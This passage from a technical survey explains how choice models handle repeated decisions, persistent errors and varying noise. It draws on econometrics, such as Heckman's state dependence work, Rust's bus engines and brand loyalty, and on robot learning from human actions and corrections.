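Later studies have supported both sides. Tsvetomira Dumbalska and colleagues (2020) had a large group choose, with real payoffs, among assets that differed in price and quality, and placed decoys throughout the range of possible values. They found a systematic pattern that included both attraction and compromise effects. In *A Zero Attraction Effect in Naturalistic Choice* (2021), Anna Trendl, Neil Stewart and Timothy Mullett tested choices among films and found no attraction effect.

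The effect therefore seems real for options that people compare number by number, and doubtful for options that they see or already know. Pedestrians see paths rather than a table of attributes, so a robot that predicts walking has more reason to correct for near-duplicates than for decoys. But if a robot asks people to compare movements described by numerical scores, adding a poor alternative might change their answer.

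If a model allows for such effects, an option's value depends on what else is available. The robot then can't learn the value once and reuse it in a new situation, as it could if the model only corrected for similarity. It also has to learn how people's valuations change with the alternatives.

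## When the same person chooses again and again

The noise in the Boltzmann choice model can represent either changes in one person's mind or lasting differences between people. An analyst who sees each person choose only once cannot tell which, but the two interpretations lead to different predictions when the same people choose repeatedly.

Suppose half of a city's commuters drive on any given day with probability 0.9, and the other half with probability 0.1. On the remaining days they take the bus. The average probability of driving is 0.5, so an analyst with one day of data would conclude that the car and the bus have equal utility. That model predicts the daily number of drivers correctly. But if the analyst also assumes that each day's choice is a fresh draw with probability 0.5, the predictions for four days are badly wrong:

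| Days driven out of four | Predicted with independent noise | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6% | 33% |
| 1 | 25% | 15% |
| 2 | 38% | 5% |
| 3 | 25% | 15% |
| 4 | 6% | 33% |

The analyst's model is also wrong about the fifth day. The odds are 6,561 to 1 that someone who drove on each of the first four days belongs to the half that usually drives. This person will drive again with probability 0.90, but the model still predicts 0.50.

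None of these commuters violates the Boltzmann model. At β = 1, each has a fixed utility difference of 2.2 between the car and the bus, with some preferring the car and others the bus, and draws independent noise every morning. A commuter's daily choices are independent for an observer who knows that commuter's tastes, but not for one who has to infer them.

### Heterogeneity and state dependence

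Heckman (1981), in *Heterogeneity and State Dependence*, set out to separate two reasons why past choices can predict later ones. Under heterogeneity, people differ in lasting ways that the analyst doesn't observe, and a past choice predicts later ones only because it reflects those differences. Under state dependence, the past choice itself affects later ones, for example by forming a habit or teaching a skill.

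The difference matters for policy because a short-term jobs programme can have lasting benefits if losing a job makes a person more likely to be unemployed years later. If some people are simply more prone to unemployment, the benefits end with the programme. Economists had defended both explanations for why unemployed people are often unemployed again.

Heckman illustrates the possibilities with urns of red and black balls. Each person draws a ball from their own urn every year, puts it back, and works that year if it is red. Identical urns that never change give independent choices. Heterogeneity means that people's urns contain different mixtures, and state dependence means that drawing a red ball adds more red balls to the urn. In an intermediate case, some of the balls are swapped at random each year, whatever colour the person drew. Past draws then help predict later ones, but recent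 draws help more than old ones. A commuter who drives for a month because of a bad knee fits this intermediate case.

The commuters show how closely heterogeneity and state dependence can resemble each other. Suppose they all start out identical, and every trip strengthens a habit. Their probability of driving depends on how many more times they have driven than taken the bus:

| Past drives minus past bus trips | Probability of driving next |
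|---|---|
| −1 | 0.18 |
| 0 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.82 |
| 2 | 0.89 |
| 4 | 0.90 |

These are the same probabilities that Bayes' rule gives for the original commuters, who have fixed tastes and no habits. Each sequence of drives and bus trips therefore has the same probability in both cities. Even with years of records, an analyst could not tell which city they came from, as long as nothing disturbed the commuters' choices.

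A disturbance would help distinguish fixed tastes from habit. Suppose roadworks force someone who has driven four times to take the bus for the next four days. A commuter with fixed tastes will then go back to driving with probability 0.90. In the city of habits, the probability is only 0.50 because the four bus trips cancel the four drives.

Without a disturbance, the analyst has to assume more. Heckman suggests, among other things, following one person long enough to see whether their probability of working changes with experience. This method can detect a skill that builds up over decades, but it would miss the commuters' habit if the records began after the first week or so, when the probabilities had already settled near 0.9 or 0.1.

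### Work histories

Heckman applied these ideas to the employment of married women in the United States. One sample contained 198 white women aged 45 to 59 in 1968. Of these women, 172 worked either in every year from 1971 to 1973 or in none of them. A model with independent errors predicted about 73, even though it accounted for education, family income, children and local unemployment.

An obvious repair is to include past work in the utility of working. Without also allowing for heterogeneity, this treats all the remaining persistence as state dependence and so exaggerates the effect of experience. Each year of recent work was then estimated to raise the utility of working by 1.46 standard deviations of the noise, compared with 0.136 in Heckman's most general model, which allowed for heterogeneity. For a woman otherwise equally likely to work or not, the first estimate implies that a year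 of recent work raises the probability of working from 0.50 to 0.93, and the second implies a rise to only 0.55.

Heckman described this as a tenfold overstatement, but in the version of the model he tentatively preferred, the effect was about 0.27, which makes the overstatement roughly fivefold. The model that included past work but ignored heterogeneity also predicted the women's later employment less accurately than the model that left out both.

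The evidence for state dependence was fairly weak. For the older women, the effect of recent work was significant at the 5% level only if the spread of the errors stayed the same from year to year. Heckman found no evidence of state dependence for women aged 30 to 44. In a separate analysis of 672 women, about half the estimated effect came from higher wages, since experience raises pay and higher pay makes working more attractive.

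Heterogeneity was stronger, but not completely fixed. The unobserved influences on a woman's choice had a correlation of about 0.92 from one year to the next and 0.85 over two years, whereas permanent differences would give the same correlation over any interval. This decline fits the urns in which some of the balls are swapped each year.

All of these estimates assume that past work does not affect the unobserved influences, an assumption Heckman could not test. If a job teaches someone a skill that the data don't record, the method counts the skill as heterogeneity, even though the job created it.

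Later research on women's employment has not settled how much of the persistence comes from lasting differences between people. *Classification error in dynamic discrete choice models* reports that Hyslop found in 1999 that the estimated importance of these differences fell sharply once the model included error terms that fade over time. It disputes this result because surveys sometimes record employment status wrongly. A wrong entry can make someone who works every year appear to have stopped for a year, so lasting differences look smaller than they are.

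### The probability of a whole record

Panel mixed logit handles heterogeneity by averaging over possible tastes, as ordinary mixed logit does, but it keeps each person's tastes the same from one choice to the next. The probability of person n's choices i_1, …, i_T is

P(i_1, …, i_T) = ∫ [P(i_1 | a) × P(i_2 | a) × … × P(i_T | a)] g(a) da

Here a again stands for tastes and g(a) for how common they are. The important detail is that the multiplication comes before the averaging. For four drives in a row, the two possible orders give

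Multiply, then average: ½ × 0.9⁴ + ½ × 0.1⁴ = 0.33

Average, then multiply: (½ × 0.9 + ½ × 0.1)⁴ = 0.06

The modeller approximates this integral with random draws of tastes, as in ordinary mixed logit. But each draw now gives the probability of the person's whole record, as the slides *Discrete Panel Data* explain. The modeller then adjusts g to make everyone's records in the data as likely as possible.

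Estimating a separate constant for each person from their own choices works badly when records are short. If someone drives on all four recorded days, the best-fitting constant is infinite, so the model predicts that this person will never take the bus. Averaging over g avoids this by using other people's choices to estimate the range of plausible tastes.

The slides illustrate the method with a survey of travellers on a 20-kilometre corridor in Sardinia, who each answered several questions about hypothetical trips. Allowing for lasting differences between travellers added one parameter and raised the log-likelihood by about 8. An increase of 2 would have been significant at the 5% level. The estimated value of time on trips to work, which planners wanted to know, fell from 0.20 to 0.17 euros per minute.

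### How much the data can show

Ignoring the correlation between a person's choices can also make estimates look too precise. Suppose an analyst observes 100 of the original commuters for ten days each, to estimate how often people in the city drive. If the 1,000 choices were independent, the standard error would be 1.6 percentage points. But the sample may happen to contain too many people who usually drive, and watching the same people for longer does not correct that. The variance of the estimate is

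(0.16 + 0.09/10) / 100

where 0.16 is the variance in the probability of driving between commuters and 0.09 is the day-to-day variance within each one. The true standard error is 4.1 points, so the 1,000 choices contain about as much information as 150 independent ones. With 100 days per commuter, the analyst would report a standard error of 0.5 points, but the true one would still be 4.0.

The overconfidence is greatest for quantities that differ between people. If the price of petrol changes from day to day, researchers can compare each commuter's response with their own behaviour on other days, so lasting differences between commuters matter less. In the Sardinian data, allowing for these differences made the travel time estimate slightly less certain and the waiting time estimate slightly more certain.

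A common remedy is to keep the simple model but calculate the standard errors by treating each person, rather than each choice, as an independent observation. This corrects the stated uncertainty without changing the estimates. The slides say that estimates which ignore the correlation are "consistent", meaning they approach the right answer as the sample grows. That is true of the population's average response, but individuals may respond more strongly than the average suggests.

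The survey by Greene and Zhang, *Nonlinear and Related Panel Data Models*, gives an exact version of this for normally distributed noise. If the variance of lasting differences is σ² and the variance of the daily noise is 1, a model that ignores the differences divides every coefficient by √(1 + σ²). When the two variances are equal, the coefficients are about 29% too small for any one person. An analyst who reads them as a measure of rationality will conclude that individuals follow their utilities less closely than they do.

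### The engines of Madison's buses

When people plan ahead, persistent errors cause a harder problem, because present choices depend on the errors people expect later. *Optimal Replacement of GMC Bus Engines* (Rust, 1987) presents the best-known economic model of such choices. It models the decisions of Harold Zurcher, who was in charge of maintenance for the buses of Madison, Wisconsin. Each month, he could keep a bus's engine or replace it with a rebuilt one. Replacement cost about $8,000, but an old engine was more likely to break down on the road.

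Zurcher gave Rust records for 162 buses over about ten years, and Rust estimated the model on 104 of them. Rust avoided differences between decision-makers by studying a single experienced manager, but Zurcher's decisions still varied. Zurcher replaced engines after about 216,000 miles on average, sometimes before 85,000 and sometimes after 385,000. If only mileage mattered, Zurcher would have replaced every engine of the same type at the same mileage. Zurcher must have used information missing from the records, such as the sound of an engine or a mechanic's report.

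Rust represented this information with random errors in the utilities of keeping and replacing the engine. With Gumbel noise, the probability of replacement comes from the soft recursion that roboticists later used for movement. For this to work, Rust needed an assumption called conditional independence. If x_t is the engine's mileage in month t, ε_t the errors and i_t the decision, it states that

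P(x_{t+1}, ε_{t+1} | x_t, ε_t, i_t) = P(ε_{t+1} | x_{t+1}) × P(x_{t+1} | x_t, i_t)

So next month's errors can depend on next month's mileage but not on this month's errors. The errors can affect how far the bus will travel only through Zurcher's decision. If an engine makes a worrying noise in March, the model gives it the same probability of replacement in April as any other engine with the same mileage.

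This assumption makes the calculation much smaller. If the modeller divides mileage into 90 bands, the recursion has to find only 90 values. If the engine also has a persistent hidden condition with 50 possible levels, Zurcher's plans depend on both mileage and condition, and the number of values rises to 4,500. Each further hidden factor of this kind multiplies that number by 50.

Conditional independence also makes the model easier to estimate. *Lecture notes* on Rust's model show that the probability of a bus's whole record becomes a product of two parts, one for the growth in mileage and one for Zurcher's decisions. The analyst can estimate how mileage grows and then use the result to estimate the costs behind the decisions. If the hidden condition persisted, the analyst would have to average over every path it might have taken, which for a bus observed for 100 months means computing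 an integral in 100 dimensions.

The independence assumption is doubtful for engines, because a faulty part seldom repairs itself. When faults persist, the engines that reach a high mileage are mostly the ones that were sound to begin with. Zurcher has little reason to replace them, so an analyst who ignores their condition could conclude that mileage hardly matters. In one group of 1975 buses, the engines that Zurcher replaced had run about 257,000 miles on average, while the five buses that never had an engine replaced had reached 337,000. We would expect this gap if some engines were consistently better than others, but independent luck would also make some engines last longer.

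Blevins (2011), in *Sequential Monte Carlo Methods for Estimating Dynamic Microeconomic Models*, proposed tracking each engine's hidden condition with a particle filter, which keeps many guesses about that condition. After every month, the filter gives more weight to the guesses under which Zurcher's decision was likely, then moves all of them forward to the next month. In the published version, Blevins applied the method to an extension of Rust's model and warned that ignoring persistent influences can cause the kind of selection bias described above.

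*Inference in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models with Serially Correlated Unobserved State Variables* (Norets, 2009) had already introduced a Bayesian alternative. This method replaces the large integral with random samples of the hidden values and the model's parameters, and it solves the planning problem efficiently. *Linear IV Regression Estimators for Structural Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues, 2018) instead uses instrumental variables, which are measured influences on the choice that are unrelated to the hidden ones.

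These methods let a model drop conditional independence, but they need more computation and further assumptions about how the hidden condition changes over time. Fixed differences between people are easier to add, because conditional independence can still hold within each type of person.

### Brand loyalty

Supermarket records provide some of the best data on repeated choices because they track the same households for years. Households often buy the brand they bought last time. Dubé, Hitsch and Rossi (2010) studied purchases of margarine and refrigerated orange juice in *State dependence and alternative explanations for consumer inertia*, and found that this inertia remained after they allowed for a wide range of differences in households' tastes.

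One check on the supermarket data was to shuffle each household's purchases into a random order. If a household repeats a brand only because it likes it, shuffling should make no difference. The original commuters, for example, make the same choice on two successive days 82% of the time, and shuffling their days would not change that figure. If the same figure came from identical commuters who tended to repeat yesterday's choice, shuffling a long record would reduce it to about 50%. The inertia in the supermarket data depended on the order of purchases, so fixed tastes could not explain all of it. However, the check would not detect the commuters' habit described earlier, because that habit depends on the total number of past trips rather than their order.

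Tastes that drift over time would also make the order of purchases matter. A household might buy the same brand of orange juice for a month because a visiting relative likes it. Price discounts help rule this out because they can make a household switch brands without any change in taste. If the household stays with the new brand when the price goes back up, the purchase itself probably affected its later choices. Dubé and colleagues concluded that drifting tastes did not explain why the order mattered.

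The size of such effects is harder to establish. When a data set begins, each household has already been shopping for years, and its earlier purchases reflect its tastes. An analyst who treats the first recorded brand as arbitrary will confuse those tastes with the effect of past purchases. Simonov, Dubé and colleagues (2020), in *State-Dependent Demand Estimation with Initial Conditions Correction*, found that common shortcuts for this problem can misstate the effect of past purchases by a factor of 2 to 2.5, even with fairly long records. Their method estimates the households' unknown starting points along with everything else. It assumes that prices and purchases had already settled into a stable pattern, which is reasonable for orange juice but not for a new product.

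Hurricanes disrupted purchases of bottled water much as the roadworks disrupted commuting. Before a storm, people buy so much water that some brands sell out, and households have to take whatever is left. *Identifying State Dependence in Brand Choice* found that households returned to their previous pattern of purchases immediately afterwards, and found no significant evidence that buying a different brand had changed their later choices.

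This is consistent with the results for margarine and orange juice, since shoppers may care less about brands of water, and a purchase in an emergency may not form a habit. But it is a strong reason to be cautious about estimates from ordinary purchase records, where nothing forces anyone to switch brands.

### Judgements that follow one another

Psychologists can remove some of these ambiguities by randomizing the order of the options, so that each option should give no information about the next. In *Serial Dependence in Visual Perception*, Jason Fischer and David Whitney (2014) showed people striped patterns at random angles and asked them to reproduce each angle. Their answers were pulled towards the angle of the previous pattern.

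*Decision Making Under the Gambler's Fallacy* (Chen, Moskowitz and Shue, 2016) found the opposite tendency in an experiment with bank loan officers in India. The officers read real loan applications in random order, six to a session, and decided whether to approve each one. When they were paid a flat fee, they were about 8 percentage points less likely to approve an application if they had approved the previous one. The effect largely disappeared when their pay depended more strongly on accuracy.

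The researchers favor the explanation that people expect random sequences to alternate more than they do, so a second good application in a row seems suspicious. They could not completely rule out that a good application makes the next one look worse by comparison.

Panel mixed logit cannot reproduce this alternation. If a fixed taste is the only link between a person's choices, the covariance between approving one application and approving a similar one equals the variance of the approval probability across people, which is never negative. Lenient officers approve many applications and strict ones few, which makes successive decisions look more alike, so an analysis that ignored these differences would underestimate how much each officer alternates.

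To represent the alternation, the modeller has to include the previous decision in the utility:

Utility of i = u_i + γy_i + error

Here y_i is 1 if the person chose i last time and 0 otherwise, and γ is positive for a habit and negative for a tendency to alternate. The bonus goes to whichever option the officer chose last time, so changing the previous decision from rejection to approval changes the utility difference between approving and rejecting by 2γ. For an application that an officer would approve about half the time, the 8-point effect therefore corresponds to a γ of about −0.16 at β = 1.

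## When a person's errors persist while working with a robot

People who steer a robot can repeat the same error many times within a single task. A robot that treats their actions as independent then counts one error as many pieces of evidence about their goal.

Suppose someone is guiding a robot arm towards one of two objects, A or B, which start out equally likely. Each step goes towards A with probability 0.7 if the goal is A and 0.3 if the goal is B. After ten steps in a row towards A, a robot that assumes independence calculates odds of

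(0.7 / 0.3)^10 ≈ 4,800 to 1

But a single habit may have produced all ten steps. For example, the person may hold the joystick in a way that always pushes the arm to one side. If the push is toward A with probability 0.7 when the goal is A and 0.3 when the goal is B, the last nine steps add no information to the first, and the correct odds are 7 to 3 in favor of A. The robot assigns A a probability of 99.98%, but in 30% of such cases the person wants B.

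Real habits probably lie somewhere between these extremes. Suppose each step after the first copies the previous one with probability r and is otherwise a fresh draw. The odds after ten steps towards A are then:

| r | Odds for A |
|---|---|
| 0 | 4,800 to 1 |
| 0.5 | 26 to 1 |
| 0.9 | 3.4 to 1 |
| 1 | 2.3 to 1 |

Even when half of the steps are fresh decisions, the robot that assumes independence overstates the odds by a factor of more than 180.

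In Javdani and colleagues' *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization* (2015), the robot's assistance increases linearly with its confidence in one goal, so a robot that is overconfident in the wrong object will pull the arm towards it. If the person in the example starts steering towards B, it takes ten steps before the robot again assigns the two objects equal probability.

One way to limit the robot's overconfidence is to let its model of the goal change over time, as *Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks* (2026) does with a particle filter. If the robot in the example assumes a 5% chance after every step that the goal has switched, its odds for A never exceed about 25 to 1, however long the person keeps going. But this works by discounting old evidence, so the robot never learns that this person's joystick drifts to one side.

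### A distribution over policies

Laidlaw and Dragan changed what the person chooses. In their model, the Boltzmann policy distribution, a person picks an entire policy and then follows it:

P(π) ∝ exp(βJ(π))

Here J(π) is the expected return of policy π, which is the total reward it earns on average, with later rewards counting slightly less. Since one policy produces all of the person's actions, each action gives information about the policy and so about later actions. The model predicts the next action by averaging over the policies that remain plausible:

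P(a_t | s_t, past) = ∫ π(a_t | s_t) P(π | past) dπ

Their commuter took route A four days in a row although route B was better. With only these two routes, a policy is a single number p, the probability of taking A on any given day. Suppose β = 1 and always taking A lowers the expected return by 3. A policy then has weight exp(−3p), and the model's probability of A on the first day is 0.28. Observing A four times multiplies each policy's weight by p⁴, which raises the probability of A on the fifth day to 0.76. The ordinary Boltzmann model's prediction would not change.

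These figures assume that all values of p are equally common before the model takes rewards into account. Laidlaw and Dragan instead used a starting distribution that favours consistent policies, which nearly always take the same action in the same situation. With their setting, the probability of A rises from 0.12 before the first day to 0.92 after the fourth. In their experiments, this setting predicted people's actions better than one that gave all policies equal weight, which supports their assumption that people are consistent.

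The model adapts more slowly to habits that greatly reduce the return. J(π) adds up a habit's losses over time, so the model gives a habit a lower probability the longer the habit is expected to last. If always taking A would lower the expected return by 30 instead of 3, and all values of p are equally common at the start, the model gives A a probability of only 0.17 after the person has taken it for four days. Laidlaw and Dragan acknowledge that their model may perform poorly when people are very far from optimal.

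Laidlaw and Dragan's model closely resembles panel mixed logit, except that the hidden trait is the person's policy rather than their tastes. Both models multiply the probabilities of a person's choices before averaging over the trait. Economists use many people's choices to estimate how common different tastes are, whereas Laidlaw and Dragan derive the distribution of policies from the reward function. If the reward function is known, as in a game with a score, they need no human data to build the model.

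### Computing the distribution

A policy specifies the probability of every action in every state, so even a small game has far too many policies to list. Laidlaw and Dragan therefore approximate the distribution over policies with neural networks. One of these, the policy network, takes the current state and a list of random numbers called a latent vector, and returns a probability for each action. The latent vector stays the same throughout a game, so each vector defines one policy and links the simulated person's actions across states.

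In a simple grid where a person carries apples around an obstacle, two numbers were enough. After training, one controlled which way the person went around the obstacle on the way to the tree, and the other controlled which way they went around it on the way back. For the cooking game described below, the researchers used 1,000 numbers because 100 did not make the policy network flexible enough to capture human behaviour.

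The policy network has to produce policies that earn a high return but also differ from one another. If it only had to earn a high return, it could ignore the latent vector and produce the same good policy every time. The researchers therefore want to maximise

average of βJ(π) + entropy of the policies

A computer can't calculate this entropy directly, so they train a second network, the discriminator, to distinguish the generated policies from policies drawn at random from the starting distribution. It sees ten states and the action taken in each, and gives a higher score d(π) to policies that look generated. With perfect training, the score is

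d(π) = log(q(π) / p_base(π))

where q(π) is how likely the policy network is to generate π, and p_base(π) is how likely π is under the starting distribution. The average score then measures how far the generated policies have moved from the starting distribution. The policy network learns by trial and error to maximise the average of βJ(π) − d(π). This is the trade-off from the derivation based on information costs, with entire policies as the options and the starting distribution as the defaults.

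Predicting a real person's actions requires inferring which policies fit that person's actions so far. The researchers first approximated the probable latent vectors with bell curves, but this was slow and could not represent several distinct possibilities. For their better method, they generated 50,000 policies, simulated a game with each, and trained a sequence model to predict each simulated player's next action from all the earlier ones. If many simulated players keep passing a counter on the same side, the model learns to predict that a real player will too.

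### Predicting people in a cooking game

Laidlaw and Dragan tested the model in Overcooked, a video game in which two players share a kitchen and earn points by cooking and delivering soup. They used recordings of pairs of people playing for about three minutes in three kitchens and had each model predict a player's next action from the game so far.

Neither the Boltzmann model nor a model of optimal play predicted people's actions better than chance. The new model did nearly as well as behaviour cloning, a form of imitation learning that needed recordings of other people in the same kitchen. In one kitchen after another, players returned to the same spot and repeated the same inefficient action. The new model learned to predict that action, while the Boltzmann model kept predicting a different one.

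Part of this difference arises because most of the recorded actions were "stay", meaning that the player did nothing. The game advances about seven times a second, which is probably faster than people make decisions. Removing the "stay" actions improved the Boltzmann model's predictions, though they were still worse than those of the new model and behaviour cloning.

In another test, the researchers removed the rewards, so the sequence model learned from completely random policies. Across all actions, it predicted about as well as the new model, largely because it predicted that people would stand still. When the researchers excluded cases of standing still, it predicted poorly. Knowing the reward therefore helps to predict where people go, but a Boltzmann model that could learn how often each player stands still would have been a fairer comparison.

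The researchers also trained robot players to cooperate with each model of a person. In all three kitchens, robots trained with the new model consistently outperformed those trained with the Boltzmann model, and approached the performance of robots trained with a copy of human players. But their partner in the test was also a simulation, trained by behaviour cloning on other recordings. Earlier work had found that scores with such a partner correlate well with scores with real people, so the result is encouraging, but it doesn't replace a test with people.

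Robots that could remember their partner's earlier actions did about as well as robots without memory. This is surprising, since the model treats earlier actions as informative. Laidlaw and Dragan suggest that robots with memory may be harder to train. Memory may also have been of little use in this test because the simulated partner in each kitchen was a single policy that blended many people's play. According to *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)* (2025), modelling a partner helps when the best way to play depends on that partner's hidden characteristics.

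Yang, Carroll and Dragan (2022), in *Optimal Behavior Prior*, combined rewards and human data in a simpler way. They trained a network to play Overcooked well, then adjusted it using a small amount of human play, so that it only had to learn from the human data how people differ from good players. The model needed much less data as a result and worked better in new kitchens. They too tested it with simulated people.

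### Tests with real partners

Later work included tests with real players. In *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents*, Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024) also gave each simulated partner a latent vector representing lasting traits such as style, skill and reaction speed. But they learned the range of partners from recorded games instead of deriving it from rewards, then trained a robot with a new simulated partner in every game.

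Eighty people recruited online played with the robots in two of the more difficult kitchens. In the harder one, where players could make onion or tomato soup, the strongest earlier method based on simulated partners scored 64. The new model, trained with the same simulated partners, scored 88. Its best version also used a few dozen recordings of human play, and beat the strongest earlier methods by 60% in one kitchen and 43% in the other.

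The method can represent only the kinds of partner in its training data. One set of simulated partners never used tomatoes, so the model trained on them never produced a partner who did, and the resulting robot played badly with people in the harder kitchen.

Chaudhary, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Human-AI Coordination through Online Adversarial Training and Generative Models*, searched the same kind of latent space for partners the robot had trouble with. They measured how much better each simulated partner scored with a copy of itself than with the robot, and concentrated training on the partners with the largest gaps. When they searched only for partners with whom the robot scored badly, they found useless ones, such as a cook who stood in a corner.

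In games with 40 people, this improved on the previous best method by 38% in the harder kitchen. It made no significant difference in the easier one, where both methods may have scored close to the maximum. These two studies show that a robot benefits from training with partners whose habits are varied but consistent, but not how much it gains by recognising the habits of the person it is playing with.

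*Distilling LLM Reasoning into an Interpretable Policy Tree for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) provides more direct evidence that prediction helps. Its robot predicts what its partner will do and chooses its own action accordingly. If it predicts that the person will deliver a finished soup, it prepares onions for the next one instead of trying to deliver the same soup. With real partners, it had a higher average score in all five kitchens than versions without one or both of these abilities, and most of the comparisons were statistically significant.

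A robot can also become too certain about a person's strategy. In *Modeling Latent Partner Strategies for Adaptive Zero-Shot Human-Agent Collaboration* (2025), one version of the robot became so confident in its first partner's strategy that it failed to revise its belief when a new partner took over. The robot in the ten-step example was similarly overconfident, but about a goal. Treating the policy as a hidden trait doesn't prevent this error if the policy can change.

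Some physical robots now use similar methods. *Learning to Assist* (2026) models a person's intention as a hidden variable, which its assembly robot infers from cues such as an outstretched hand. The training demonstrations include moments when the person's intention changes.

### Corrections that belong together

People also correct robots by pushing them, and several pushes may be part of one plan. *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* (Li, Canberk and colleagues, 2021) studied two robot arms that carried a bag of groceries to the wrong side of a table. A person could push only one arm at a time. Pushing the first arm in the right direction also squeezed or stretched the bag, and pushing the second arm restored its shape. A robot that interprets the first push on its own will conclude that the person doesn't care about the bag.

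For example, suppose that moving the bag to the correct side is worth 2 to the person, and each push takes effort worth 0.5. Stretching the bag subtracts 3 if the person cares about its shape and nothing otherwise. In this simplified case, the first push moves the bag to the correct side and the second only restores its shape. Compared with doing nothing, the totals are:

| | Cares about the shape | Doesn't care |
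|---|---|---|
| After the first push | −1.5 | 1.5 |
| After both pushes | 1 | 1 |

At β = 1, a robot that compares each push only with not pushing gives the first push a probability of 0.18 if the person cares and 0.82 if they don't. The odds are then 4.5 to 1 that the person doesn't care. The second push is evidence that the person does care, but it only reduces the odds to 1.8 to 1, so the robot still reaches the wrong conclusion.

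Li and colleagues score the sequence as a whole. Their measure, which they call accumulated evidence, adds up the reward of the robot's path after each push, gives earlier paths less weight, and subtracts the effort of all the pushes:

D = Σ_k α^(K−k) R(path after push k) − γ Σ_k |push k|²

Here K is the number of pushes, α sets the weight given to earlier paths, and γ sets the penalty for effort. Under the Boltzmann formula, the probability of a sequence of pushes is proportional to exp(D). To avoid summing over every possible sequence, the robot compares the observed D with the highest D that someone with the same preferences could have achieved.

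If only the final path counts in the example, someone who cares about the bag could do no better than these two pushes. Someone who doesn't care would have done 0.5 better by stopping after the first. The observed sequence is therefore about 1.6 times as likely if the person cares.

The separate method wrongly treats each push as the last. As with walking, a Boltzmann choice of a whole sequence is equivalent to a series of separate choices, provided that the utility of each includes the value of what can follow. If the robot accounts for the possibility that the person will push the second arm next, the probability that someone who cares about the bag makes the first push rises from 0.18 to 0.75. The robot can then multiply the probabilities of the two pushes without drawing the wrong conclusion. Explaining the example therefore requires a model of the person's plan, but not correlated noise.

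In the experiment, nine people each corrected the arms in five trials. The researchers told them which preferences to convey, and the robot had to identify these from three possibilities.

| What the robot used | Correct inferences |
|---|---|
| The whole sequence of pushes | 82% |
| Each push separately | 31% |
| Only the final path | 53% |

Treating the pushes separately gave the robot no useful information about the person's preferences, because it did no better than random guessing, which would be correct a third of the time. The final path was also a poor guide to those preferences, because people could not fix both arms at once. Some parts of the path had the right distance from obstacles and others had the right bag shape, but no part had both.

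This is a small study, and a robot that had to choose among many possible preferences would probably make more mistakes. A web-based experiment with 15 people gave similar results. Using the whole sequence was most accurate with one or two simulated robots. Using the final path was nearly as accurate with one robot, which people could correct almost perfectly, but much less accurate with two.

### When people intervene

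A correction also gives information through its timing. Suppose a robot arm passes over hole A after four seconds and carries on towards hole B. Someone who wants hole A has little reason to intervene before then, so their chance of doing so might be 5% in each of the first four seconds and 50% per second afterwards. Someone who wants hole C, in the opposite direction, might have a 50% chance in every second from the start. If the person first touches the arm in the fifth second, the odds for A over C are

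(0.95⁴ × 0.5) / 0.5⁵ ≈ 13 to 1

before the robot has even felt the direction of the push.

But this calculation treats every second of waiting as a separate decision to leave the robot alone. If the person was looking elsewhere for the first four seconds, their waiting gives no evidence about the goal, and the odds are even. Inferring the goal from timing can therefore lead to the same overconfidence as inferring it from a sequence of steps.

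In *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing*, Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald (2026) studied when people correct a robot, using data from 120 people who each watched a robot arm place blocks in matching holes 64 times and could correct it by hand. A model that used seven features of the robot's movement predicted interventions better than one that used only a Boltzmann measure of the movement's efficiency. They conclude that people's decisions depend on the history of the movement, not only its current state. But both models had access to that history, so the comparison mainly shows that people respond to more than efficiency.

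For corrections during the first 90% of the movement, combining the timing with the position and direction of the first touch helped the robot infer the goal early. When the researchers included later corrections, adding the timing made the inference worse. Timing also added nothing once the person had let go of the arm, because people usually released it very close to the goal.

Wang and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, then used 876 of these corrections to separate what people reveal before and after they intervene. They assumed that the robot's behaviour looks worse and worse to a person until the person steps in, so each moment before the intervention is better than the next. They also assumed that, after the intervention, every point on the corrected path is better than the matching point on the robot's planned path. They trained a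 separate model of the person's values on each set of comparisons.

The model trained on behaviour before the intervention was better at forecasting when the person would step in, with an average error of roughly one second. The model trained on the corrected path was particularly good at inferring the goal. Using both models gave strong results on both tasks, but did not significantly outperform the better single model on either. Performance was similar for people whose corrections were not in the training data.

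To test whether history matters, the researchers shuffled the order of the values leading up to each intervention. This made forecasts worse for five of the six models they compared, including the combined one. The order therefore contains information, but shuffling also hides which value is the most recent, so forecasts would get worse even if people reacted only to what the robot was doing at that moment.

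The forecasting test was also easier than real use. The models knew the true goal, and every movement in the test ended in an intervention, so they had to predict when people would step in but not whether they would. The researchers have not yet used the learned values to control a robot. In their previous work with the same participants, people intervened earlier, and sometimes unnecessarily, when the robot seemed more competent. An early push may therefore reflect someone's opinion of the robot as well as their goal.

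### Treating a habit as a preference

A defender of the ordinary Boltzmann model could reply that it needs a better reward function, not a new kind of noise. The model failed to learn from the commuter's four days on route A because Laidlaw and Dragan assumed that the rewards were known and fixed. If the robot is uncertain about the rewards, it can infer that this commuter likes route A, perhaps for its view, and it will then predict A on the fifth day. The noise can remain independent, because the unknown reward links one day's choice to the next.

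*AssistanceZero* (2025) applies this approach with about 10^400 possible reward functions. Its model of a person depends only on the current state and the person's reward function, but with so many possibilities, a reward function can describe very specific goals and could also describe many habits.

One disadvantage of this approach is that it requires a lot of data. As Laidlaw and Dragan point out, using a reward function flexible enough to fit anything people do amounts to imitation learning, and loses the advantages of a reward function with only a few weights.

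The other disadvantage is that the robot treats a habit as a preference, which matters once it has to help the person as well as predict their actions. If a cook always walks the long way around a counter because they haven't noticed a gap, a robot that has learned a reward for the long way may also take it when the cook asks it to bring a plate quickly. The robot can't tell from the cook's path alone whether the cook likes the long way, but it could ask.

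## When the amount of noise varies

Even if a person's errors are independent from one choice to the next, their size may vary from day to day and from person to person. A separate β for each person or situation could represent this variation, but the Boltzmann formula contains β only in the product βu, so people with twice as much noise have the same choice probabilities as people who care half as much about everything in the utility function.

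### Noisy or indifferent

Suppose a researcher surveys two groups of commuters with the same tastes. For everyone, a minute of travel subtracts 0.1 units of utility and a euro subtracts 0.5. The rested group answers in the morning with β = 1, and the tired group answers late at night with β = 0.5. An analyst who fixes β at 1, as economists often do, gets these estimates:

| | Rested group | Tired group |
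|---|---|---|
| Effect of one minute | −0.10 | −0.05 |
| Effect of one euro | −0.50 | −0.25 |
| Probability of choosing a bus that is ten minutes faster | 0.73 | 0.62 |
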